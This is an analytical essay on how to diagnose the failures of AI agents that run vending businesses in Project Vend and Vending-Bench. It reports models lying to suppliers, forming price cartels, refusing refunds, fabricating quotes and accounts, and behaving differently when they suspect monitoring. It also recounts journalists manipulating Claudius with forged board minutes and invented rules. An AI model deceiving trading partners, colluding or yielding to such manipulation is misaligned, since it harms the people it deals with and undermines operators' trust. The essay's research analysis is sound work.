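Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it ended above the starting balance of $500 in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Given Sonnet's overall average, its three good runs must have ended at about $3,370 on average. In its best run, it tracked the stock and average daily sales of each product and discovered that sales rose on weekends. Its shortest run, in which it reported the daily fee to the FBI, covered about 18 simulated days. Besides misunderstanding the delivery date, the model thought that the simulation would end after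 ten days without sales, when it would actually end after ten days of failing to pay the daily fee.

Replacing GPT-4o with Sonnet would have raised the average more than sixfold, mainly by increasing what the agent earned when nothing went badly wrong. Sonnet was still prone to the same kind of collapse, so someone who looked only at the average could have wrongly concluded that the stronger model had overcome the weaker one's problem. To find out whether a new model prevents a particular mistake, the researcher has to count how often that mistake occurs, because profits also depend on everything else the agent does.

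Sonnet sometimes ran the shop well with the same prompt and tools, so a stronger model isn't always necessary to prove that a mistake is avoidable. A swap therefore also needs the usual comparison with unchanged reruns.

### The newer rankings

Andon Labs has since replaced this test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders and a clearer explanation of the scoring. The score is now the money in the bank after a simulated year. Because the task, the tools and the score all changed, the difference between the old and new results does not measure how much the models improved.

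By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The most successful models kept using their tools at a steady rate through the year and were good at getting cheap products, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers. Their profits were also fairly consistent. Andon Labs gives Astra's average over five runs with a margin of ±$1,074. A single run that ended near zero would have raised the standard error to at least $3,900, so Astra almost certainly had no such run. By the same calculation, neither did any of the other nine models in the public top ten.

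Swapping one model for another cannot reveal a mistake that they all make, and the models tested may share some. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. The estimate does not come from a person's run, but if it is even roughly right, all the models are missing good opportunities.

The models get the same task, so the ranking also shows what happens when a newer model replaces an older one from the same series. The table combines the public ranking with figures from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

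| Older model | Newer model | Average balance, older | Average balance, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | $9,619 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $8,018 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $11,182 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 | $35 | $3,887 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | $9,047 | $10,537 |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | $8,314 | $8,164 |

Newer models usually earned more. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but the difference may be due to chance, since Opus 5's average has a margin of ±$2,094. More runs would settle the matter, but a simulated year costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so a hundred runs would cost about $10,400 and $81,000 respectively.

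The models' conduct changed along with their profits. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six games in which it competed with other agents, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before. These differences make profits harder to interpret, because lying can raise them. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. A model may therefore earn more than its predecessor because it is more willing to deceive, even if it reasons no better.

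Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. One of Opus 5.5's price lists was easy to classify as a lie because every price on it was between 78% and 80% of what the agent had really paid, a pattern that forgetting is unlikely to produce.

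A new model may also know about the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original Vending-Bench paper that every product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a measure of how strongly demand responded to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came twelfth.

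Fable 5.2 therefore had background knowledge that a real shopkeeper would lack, yet eleven models did better. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, but we can't tell from the transcript alone. A researcher could test this by changing the names and recognisable details of the simulation and seeing whether the orders grew. The result also matters for Claudius, because a model may behave differently in a simulation it recognises than in an office shop with real customers.

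### The same model with more reasoning

Users can set how much some models reason before acting. Changing this setting is a cleaner test of weak reasoning than changing the model, because the model's knowledge and dispositions from training stay the same. If Claudius sold cubes at a loss because it had the cost but didn't compare it with the price, more reasoning should help. If it didn't have the cost, more reasoning should help only by prompting it to search for it.

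Andon Labs tried this with two models in its simulated business, Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 when run at Max, its highest reasoning setting. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reducing the reasoning to High made Opus 4.8 do much better, although still not as well as Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs suggests the likely reason is that the change, which was meant to affect only reasoning, also affected the agent's memory. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High. That text filled the context window sooner, so the agent had to condense its history more than twice as often, and each time it could lose facts it still needed.

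This explanation is plausible but untested. The extra reasoning may have done harm in another way, such as by leading the agent to talk itself into bad plans. In the trust game described earlier, Llama 3.3 cooperated far less when it reasoned before answering. A researcher could separate the two explanations by running Opus 4.8 at Max with a larger context window, so that it condensed its history only as often as at High. If its profits rose to the level at High, lost memory would explain the difference. The opposite test would keep the model at High and condense its history twice as often.

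Opus 4.8 at High and the older Opus 4.7 at Max used about the same number of reasoning tokens, yet Opus 4.7 earned more. The rest of the gap must therefore come from the content of the reasoning or some other difference between the models, rather than from the amount of reasoning.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's results, by contrast, stayed in roughly the same range at every reasoning setting, well below those of Opus 4.7. Too little reasoning was evidently not the cause. Poor reasoning still might be, because the setting changes how much a model thinks but not how well, and a model that starts from a wrong assumption may only elaborate on it when it reasons for longer.

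Both experiments measured a whole year of trading, which gives small changes time to affect the agent's memory and the state of the business. For the tungsten cube, a researcher could vary the reasoning setting at a single decision, just after a customer asks for a price. The invoice would be in the context window in every run, and one answer would add too little text to push it out. If longer reasoning then stopped the below-cost sales, missing or lost information could not explain the improvement. The agent might have done the calculation it had skipped before, or reconsidered whether to please the customer. Its written reasoning could suggest which, but to test the second explanation, the researcher would have to keep the reasoning setting fixed and change how strongly the agent is inclined to please.

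## Changing the persona, the instructions or the trained disposition

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful. It describes the agents as making decisions more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a hard-nosed trader. To test this, a researcher can keep the same model and rewrite its role or instructions, or put a second agent with a stricter role in charge of it. The developer can also change the training itself, which comes closest to the suspected cause but is the hardest change to make without altering what the model knows and can do.

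### Rewording the role

In the first phase, Anthropic had already cast Claudius as the machine's owner, and Claudius still made the mistakes. The role may have reduced them, though. Nobody ran the same shop with the model cast as an office assistant, and that version might have given away twice as much.

Anthropic reports that the better prompts it wrote for the second phase helped reduce unwise discounts. But it also acknowledges that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Fewer requests would lead to fewer discounts whatever the prompt, so the share of requests that Claudius granted would have been a better measure than the number of discounts.

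In Andon Labs' simulated business, the system prompt includes the instruction "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Observers disagree about how to interpret misconduct under that instruction. Some think the instruction permits hard dealing, and that a model can bluff in a game and still be honest elsewhere. Others think an honest agent would refuse to cheat anyway, or would at least check that the operator meant it. Running the same models again without the instruction would show how much it affects their behavior, but Andon Labs appears not to have published such a run.

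It has published the opposite comparison, in which different models get the same wording. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. Opus 4.7 paid none, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them. Opus 4.7 also invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers, while the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. The instruction cannot explain this difference, because both models had it. Opus 4.7 might still have acted differently without the instruction, but only a run without it could show that.

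The same words may also affect two models differently. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that a prompt as long as theirs might favour one model over another for reasons people don't understand. A researcher comparing two personas should therefore write each in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents sell at the same location. Its prompt includes a threat to shut down agents that earn too little, according to a profile of the firm titled *Andon Labs*. Comparing an agent's conduct in the two versions would not isolate the effect of the threat, because the competitive version also adds rivals to undercut or collude with.

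The closest example to a clean change of instructions involves a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and performance report published with the model in May, describes tasks on a computer screen that Anthropic had made impossible. In one, the user asks the model to tag an entry in a software project's issue list, but the entry doesn't exist. The model should report this and wait. An overeager model creates a new entry, tags it and doesn't tell the user. As with Claudius's invented Venmo account, the agent completes the request by making something up.

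Anthropic ran these tasks with system prompts that either encouraged or discouraged such behaviour. Opus 4.8 did it less often than any earlier Claude model under every prompt, and a discouraging prompt reduced its rate further, so both the model and the instructions made a difference. However, these prompts addressed the behaviour directly. A model that stops improvising when told to is following instructions, but it may be as eager as before to finish the job.

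In Anthropic's Project Deal, asking for aggressive bargaining made no detectable difference to prices, but the participants had chosen their own styles. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only an agent's persona and checks whether a documented mistake, such as selling the cubes below cost, disappears.

### What a persona swap could show

If a researcher ran that experiment, replacing the obliging shopkeeper with a hard-nosed merchant, and Claudius still sold cubes at a loss, eagerness to please could still be the cause. That disposition comes from training that shaped the whole model, whereas the persona is a few lines of text at the start of the input. Those lines may have little influence after weeks of friendly messages from customers and friendly replies from Claudius.

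The model may also play the part without changing its decisions. The agent that bargained as a down-and-out cowboy kept up the act throughout Project Deal, and a Claudius playing a merchant might complain about its margins but still grant the discount. To check whether the new persona affected the model's decisions, the researcher can look at choices where the merchant and the shopkeeper should differ but neither choice would be a mistake, such as the opening price of an ordinary snack. If those prices don't change, the new persona was too weak to test whether the old one caused the mistake.

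If the agent stops selling at a loss, the result is ambiguous in another way, because a description of a character usually contains information. "You are a merchant who never sells below cost" includes a rule and a reminder that costs matter. Even from "hard-nosed", the agent can infer something about what its operator wants. Claudius worked in Anthropic's office and served Anthropic's staff, so it might reasonably have thought the shop was a staff perk and that the company would not mind losing a little money on it. An agent that believed this would be missing a fact about its assignment. A sterner persona would correct the belief, and the improvement would look as if it came from making the agent less eager.

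A third arm, the informed shopkeeper, can help separate these effects. It keeps the obliging shopkeeper but adds, in neutral words, what the merchant persona implies: the operator wants a profit, the shop is not a perk, and prices should cover costs. If Claudius sold below cost in 60% of runs as the original shopkeeper, 25% as the merchant, and 30% as the informed shopkeeper, nearly all the benefit would have come from the information. If the informed shopkeeper still sold below cost in 55% of runs, most of the benefit would have come from the change of character, and a disposition would be the better explanation.

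Testing a persona in a real shop is complicated because customers may ask a gruff merchant for fewer discounts. The persona would then reduce the pressure on the agent without making it any better at resisting pressure. Replaying the same customer messages to every version of Claudius would prevent this.

### Knowing better and complying anyway

Researchers have separated knowledge from compliance more successfully in chat models that only answer messages. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues sent five models nonsensical requests, each treating two names for one drug as two different drugs. One request was for a note warning people about new side effects of Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen, and advising them to take acetaminophen instead.

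The models could match the brand names to the generic ones, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they mostly wrote the notes anyway. Some complied with every request. Chen, Gao and colleagues then changed the prompt to give the models explicit permission to refuse and to ask them to recall facts about the drugs before answering. With both changes, the best models refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Further training on examples of illogical requests also made models refuse more often.

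Neither change gave the model any information about the drugs. The prompt to recall affects the model's reasoning by getting it to use a fact it already has, while permission to refuse affects its willingness to comply. A researcher could make the same two changes to Claudius's prompt, separately and together, by adding permission to refuse any request and an instruction to recall what an item cost before answering. If permission alone stopped the bad sales, Claudius could already tell they were bad.

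Giving a model permission to refuse doesn't test its disposition alone either, because it also corrects any mistaken belief that the model must comply. The models in this study also replied only once, to a single request. Claudius's customers came back, compared notes and argued, and a sentence of permission that works for one reply may not keep working through a month of such conversations.

### A stricter role for the same model

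In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic made Seymour Cash, the chief executive from the onion contract, Claudius's manager. Anthropic wanted to put Claudius under more pressure to perform and to stop it from handing out discounts and free goods. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to Cash over a Slack channel. In one message, Cash said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%.

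Anthropic found that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. The manager was meant to stop both. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash also turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or roughly eight requests in every nine.

The switch from discounts to refunds may have cost money. The shop loses part of the price on a discount and all of it on a refund or credit. Suppose an item sells for $10 and the typical discount is 20%. If the chief executive cuts discounts from 100 to 20, the shop saves $160, but if refunds also rise from 10 to 30, it loses $200 and is worse off than before. A researcher who counted only discounts would have judged the chief executive a success. Anthropic does not report the actual sums, but it thinks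 the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

A disposition to please would explain this pattern, since agents that can no longer satisfy customers with discounts would find another way to do it. Weak reasoning would also explain it, if neither agent took into account that a refund costs more than a discount. Part of the rise may also be due to growth, which we can't rule out because Anthropic reports changes in numbers without relating them to sales. The shop was adding new machines and new cities, and if sales had tripled, three times as many refunds would be the same rate as before. Some of those refunds must also have been deserved.

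The manager's good results are no easier to interpret. Its arrival brought a new character, numerical targets, a rule about margins and an extra step before any concession. The rule is information, and the extra step might have discouraged Claudius from offering discounts even if nobody had ever said no. Several comparisons would help:

- a simple program that approves every request, to measure the effect of having to ask;
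- the rule about margins in Claudius's own prompt, with no manager;
- a manager with the same prompt as Cash but running on another developer's model.

The last of these is the most relevant to disposition. Cash, the manager, and Claudius, the shopkeeper, ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots. If a different model in the same job refused most requests, the leniency came from the model, not the job. As with any swap, this wouldn't show which feature of the model was responsible.

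A stern title might also do little to change a model that tends to be accommodating. Cash, the manager, rarely had to disappoint a customer directly. Its requests came from Claudius, the shopkeeper, which had already received the customer's account and was passing it on. Cash may have been as accommodating to Claudius as Claudius was to customers.

The two agents did not keep each other in check. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that they had chatted all night, sending increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". More aggressive prompting eventually stopped this. According to its show notes, the Latent Space interview discusses why systems of several agents can drift back into behaving like a helpful assistant.

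Employees could also persuade Claudius to replace that manager. During a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius believed an employee who claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. After a proposal to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive, and Anthropic had to reinstate Cash.

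Customers who set out to exploit the shop also got past the arrangement in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which tried a version with one agent running the kiosk and another as its boss. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the kiosk agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters tested both the first-phase and the second-phase set-ups, so some of the losses may have happened without the boss in place.

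### Taking a piece of training away

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that part of Claude Opus 4.7's training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. That part was meant to teach business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, which are other agents that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic left it out of the next model, Opus 4.8. In Andon Labs' simulated business, Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misconduct, but it earned much less. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

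Both models had the usual training as assistants, so this did not test the removal of helpfulness. Anthropic removed something that had counteracted the old trusting, accommodating habits, and the natural prediction is that those habits would return.

The table gives the average final balances for the two models at two settings for how much they reason before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
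|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |

The apparent cost of dropping the training is more than three times as large at Max as at High, because more reasoning raised Opus 4.7's result by about $3,000 and lowered Opus 4.8's by about $2,800. If Andon Labs is right that the longer reasoning at Max made Opus 4.8 lose some of its memory, part of the $7,945 gap there was not caused by the missing business training. The gap is $5,150 between Opus 4.8 at High and Opus 4.7 at Max, which used about the same amount of reasoning.

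The smallest of these differences could be due to chance. Anthropic gives no margins of error for the balances, but Andon Labs reports $10,937 ± $1,181 for Opus 4.7. If that margin is a standard error and the other averages are about as uncertain, the standard error of a difference is about $1,670. The gap would then be only 1.3 standard errors at High but nearly five at Max.

Andon Labs' account of what went wrong is more informative than the balances. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. These failures are consistent with Anthropic's removal of the training. So is the finding elsewhere in the system card that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody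 hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Other failures on the list are harder to explain by a wish to please customers. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization. These look like problems of planning or memory. In the competitive version, it priced Coke well above its rivals and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". An agent whose main fault was a wish to please its customers would probably have lowered it.

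The news article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* concludes that Anthropic improved the model's honesty at least partly by skipping this training. That is plausible, and Anthropic presumably had evidence for its decision, since it monitors how different kinds of training affect its models' conduct. But the system card doesn't compare two models that differ only in this training. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, so plenty else had changed, and any of it could have affected both honesty and profits.

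Even a perfect comparison might not show whether a mistake came from an inclination or a missing skill, because training affects both. Opus 4.8 may have paid for the membership because it tends to trust whoever writes to it, or because it had never learned what such a scam looks like. As in the drug study, a researcher could show Opus 4.8 the supplier's offer in a fresh conversation and ask whether it was a good deal. If the model identified the fraud there but paid for the membership in the simulation, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

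### Honesty, profit and more than one disposition

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but results from other models make it doubtful that lying was the source of Opus 4.7's profits. In the competitive version, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 without inventing quotes or withholding refunds. Claude Fable 5, which came out shortly after Opus 4.8, went back to lying to suppliers and still earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that it also finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the more honest Opus 4.8 when the three competed. Lying can still help in a particular negotiation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids on its way to a record balance.

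These results also suggest that "too eager to please" is too coarse a description of what training does, because a model that is scrupulous towards one party can be ruthless towards another. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 10% of the time. Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Opus 5.5 rejected every cartel but, according to Andon Labs, misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed.

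The trusting models' mistakes can be divided in the same way. Claudius gave in to customers, Cash gave in to Claudius, and Opus 4.8 gave in to suppliers. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and in one case paid a supplier that had gone out of business. A general habit of accommodating whoever is writing would explain all of these mistakes, but so would several separate habits, in which case a change that fixed one would not fix the others.

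Models can also behave similarly for different reasons. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it tended to write that collusion was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 often identified its setting as a simulation, and sometimes speculated about what punishments the simulation's designers might have programmed. If its written reasons are the real ones, its good behaviour could weaken in a shop where checks seemed unlikely. A researcher could test this by changing only the sentences about how closely the agent is monitored.

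A direct test of Anthropic's suspicion about helpfulness would have to start before the model is finished. The developer would finish training several copies of one partly trained model, using the same data except for one ingredient. One copy would get the usual rewards for satisfying requests. Another would get fewer of them, or would lose reward for agreeing to a request that harmed its operator. A third would get training against adversarial agents, which Anthropic dropped. Each copy would then run the same shop with the same prompt, tools and customers. Outside the shop, each would also answer the same factual questions about costs and scams, to reveal any differences in knowledge.

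Only a developer can do this, and none appears to have published such an experiment for an agent running a business. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training that would improve its models' business abilities while keeping them honest. Running Claudius's shop with such a model would be a good test. Suppose the model had practised only against dishonest suppliers. If it also stopped selling cubes to colleagues at a loss, that would be evidence of one underlying tendency to give in. If it caught every supplier's deception but still handed out discount codes, its leniency towards customers would need a separate explanation.

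## Changing several things at once

In the second phase of Project Vend, reported in December 2025, Anthropic made about ten changes over several months to repair its shop, without testing them one at a time. Some gave Claudius facts or helped it keep track of them. Others altered the model, its instructions and the agents around it. The shop recovered, and Anthropic has a view about which changes helped most.

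### The second phase of Project Vend

Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It didn't train either model for shopkeeping, and it added no new defences against manipulation. The other changes were:

- customer-relationship software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders;
- an inventory system that always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item;
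- a web browser for checking prices and delivery times and comparing suppliers;
- payment links, so that Claudius could collect the money before it ordered the goods;
- a tool for setting itself reminders, and another for making feedback forms;
- a required procedure, under which Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools when a customer asked for a new product;
- revised prompts;
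- two more agents, the chief executive Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods.

Claudius became much better at ordinary business. It reliably found goods, priced them to leave a margin, and completed sales. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October.

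Some types of tungsten cube made a profit, but Anthropic says this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. So a change in the business partly fixed the shop's most famous mistake, and that change would have helped even an agent that priced cubes as carelessly as before.

Staff could still exploit Claudius's eagerness to please. It went along with the illegal onion contract and the bogus election of a new chief executive, and employees persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. Some items also still sold below cost, including the shop's own branded hats. The Decoder puts the loss on the hats at 50%, and Anthropic wasn't entirely sure why it happened. This may not have been a mistake, since selling branded hats cheaply can be sensible advertising. It is also unclear whether Clothius could see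 costs as Claudius could.

### Anthropic's ranking of the changes

Anthropic counted the required procedure among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to hastily quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Once it had to check both, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, both more realistic. Anthropic compared the procedure to the checklists companies use to preserve lessons from past mistakes.

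Anthropic wrote that the research tools had also helped a lot, and that better prompts had reduced unwise discounts. It considered Clothius a success, partly because Claudius could then concentrate on food and drinks, but thought the chief executive had been little help and perhaps a hindrance. It called the newer models a major change but did not compare their contribution with the procedure's. A heading in The Decoder's article says that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence. Supporting that claim would require a test of the procedure with Sonnet 3.7, or of Sonnet 4.5 without the procedure, and Anthropic reports neither.

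The ranking is plausible, especially since Anthropic saw the quotes change in the way the procedure would be expected to change them. But the cost display and the browser would also be expected to raise prices that were too low. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not cleanly separated and that it revised the set-up throughout.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), released at the end of August, describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. At one customer's office, a chief executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had already worked with two other agents for months. Andon Labs does not name the customer, but the arrangement matches Anthropic's. None of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by then. If this was Claudius's shop, a newer model and a manager had not been enough to make it meaningfully profitable, which fits Anthropic's low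 opinion of the manager. The steady profits began in October, just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. This suggests that the new model made the difference, unless the required checks began at about the same time.

An unchanged shop, still running on Sonnet 3.7 with the old tools, would have shown what happened to profits without any of these changes. Anthropic had no such shop, and several other things could have improved the results:

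- Besides tiring of pressing for discounts, Anthropic's staff made fewer attempts to trick Claudius.
- Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened in the businesses it ran. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could be an effective counterweight to exploitative requests, and more reminders in the autumn could have raised profits.
- The shop opened more machines, in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations.
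- The range of goods changed. Suppose snacks earn a 5% margin and custom merchandise earns 40%. If merchandise grows from nothing to half of sales, the overall margin rises from 5% to 22.5% without any improvement in how the agents set prices.

### Both versions in one newsroom

Anthropic wanted customers who were still interested in tricking Claudius, so it lent a machine to The Wall Street Journal and let its journalists test the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article in To Vima.

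The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed the rules while only a handful of colleagues were in its Slack channel. Then nearly 70 journalists got access. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and after more than 140 messages it announced a one-day free-for-all. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, so it reduced every price to zero. The PlayStation, the wine and the live fish also date from this period, before the chief executive arrived. Claudius ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

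After a week, the newsroom moved to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long came back with a PDF that presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun and joy to the newsroom. She had also forged minutes in which the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

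The trial is the closest thing to a comparison of the two phases, because the office and many of the customers were the same. It shows that the second version's improvements were not enough to protect the shop from determined customers, but not how much they helped. The second version may have been harder to fool, since Long needed forged corporate records, while Barry had needed only an invented rule. But Long had also practiced on the first version for a week, and she might have used the forgeries anyway.

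A better test would have used two newsrooms. One could start with the old version and the other with the new, then swap after a week. Averaging the difference between the versions over both newsrooms would largely cancel the effect of practice, if practice helped customers about equally in each. Even then, the test would compare whole bundles of changes, so it couldn't separate the manager's effect from the model's.

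Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up with instructions, conversations and history, so that it lost track of its goals. A researcher could test this by showing the forged documents to a fresh copy of the second version with an almost empty context window. If that copy also gave everything away, the mistake would not require a full context window. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Claude's users get, so other versions of the model might have resisted better.

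A later agent, Andon Labs' Vendo, did resist a forgery. Lichtenberg reports that before the Fortune conference in June 2026, an editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead asking Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, and Vendo refused. But both the agent and the forgery were different, and nobody showed the same letter to Claudius.

### Two changes that work only together

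A factorial design separates the effects of several changes by trying every combination of them. Two changes give four combinations, or arms, which researchers call a 2 by 2 design. In an invented example, a researcher runs Claudius 100 times in each arm and counts the runs in which it sells a cube below cost.

| | Obliging shopkeeper | Stricter role |
|---|---|---|
| Cost not shown | 60% | 50% |
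| Cost shown | 55% | 10% |

Showing the cost alone lowers the rate by 5 points, and the stricter role alone lowers it by 10. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would lower it by 15 points, to 45%. In fact it falls to 10%, which is 35 points lower. These 35 points are the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other:

**interaction = effect of showing the cost in the stricter role − its effect in the obliging role = (50 − 10) − (55 subtracted from 60) = 40 − 5 = 35 points**

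We would expect this result if either the missing cost or the eagerness to please is enough by itself to cause most of the bad sales.

A researcher who tested the changes separately would miss this. With 100 runs per arm, the rough 95% interval for the effect of showing the cost alone is −9 to +19 points. For the stricter role alone, it is −4 to +24. Neither result is statistically significant, so the researcher might conclude that neither the missing fact nor the disposition mattered. Both changes together give a reduction of 50 points, with an interval from 39 to 61. The interaction is harder to measure because its estimate combines the random errors of all four arms, so its interval is wider, from 17 to 53 points.

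It is hard to rank repairs that an operator adds one after another, as Anthropic did, because their apparent effects can depend on the order. With the same figures, whichever change the shop makes last seems to account for most of the improvement. If the shop adds the cost display first and the stricter role second, the rate falls from 60% to 55% and then to 10%, so the role looks nine times as effective as the display. In the opposite order, the rate falls from 60% to 50% and then to 10%, so the display looks four times as effective as the role.

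Removing the changes one at a time from the finished shop doesn't settle the ranking either. The rate rises by 40 points without the cost display and by 45 without the stricter role. Those increases add up to 85 points, although the two changes together lowered the rate by only 50. There is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

The procedure and the research tools in Claudius's shop probably interacted in this way. Claudius had a search tool when it priced the cubes but didn't use it, and an instruction to research every price would have achieved little without such a tool. If each depends on the other, asking which one helped more makes little sense.

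Changes can also overlap. The cost display and the required price check both show Claudius the cost before it quotes a price. Suppose either one alone lowers the rate of bad sales from 60% to 20%, and having both also leaves it at 20%. Removing just one from a shop that has both would then change nothing. A researcher who tested each removal separately might decide that neither change was needed, discard both, and return the rate to 60%.

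### Sixteen combinations, or eight

Four changes, each present or absent, make 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). In Claudius's case, the four changes could be the cost display, the stricter role, the required check and a newer model.

Every run in the factorial design provides information about all four changes, so the large number of arms isn't wasteful. With 16 arms of 100 runs each, 800 of the 1,600 runs have the cost display and 800 don't, and the other three changes are equally common in both groups. A one-at-a-time experiment of the same size would have five arms of 320 runs, so it would compare only 320 runs with 320 for each change. When failure rates are near 50%, the standard error of an effect is about 2.5 percentage points in the factorial design and 4 in the one-at-a-time design.

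However, the larger comparison estimates an average effect. In the invented example, showing the cost helps by 22.5 points on average, which is far from its effect in either role, so the researcher still has to look at each combination separately.

Running only half of the sixteen combinations can be enough. One good choice is the eight with an even number of changes: the unchanged shop, the six shops with two changes, and the shop with all four. Each change is present in four of these and absent from the other four, so the researcher can still estimate its average effect.

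Running only half the combinations makes some interactions indistinguishable. To measure the interaction between the cost display and the stricter role, the researcher compares the shops that have both or neither with the shops that have only one. In the half design, each shop has an even number of changes, so every shop with both or neither of these also has both or neither of the other two, the required check and the newer model. The same comparison therefore also measures the interaction between those two, and a large result could come from either pair or both. A follow-up experiment that varies only the cost display and the role would show which. The half design also mixes each change's own effect with any three-way interaction among the others, which researchers usually assume to be small.

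The second phase of Project Vend had about ten changes, which would make 1,024 combinations. Some statistical designs can estimate ten separate effects from as few as 12 combinations, but they assume that interactions between the changes are negligible. That assumption is probably wrong for a tool and an instruction to use it.

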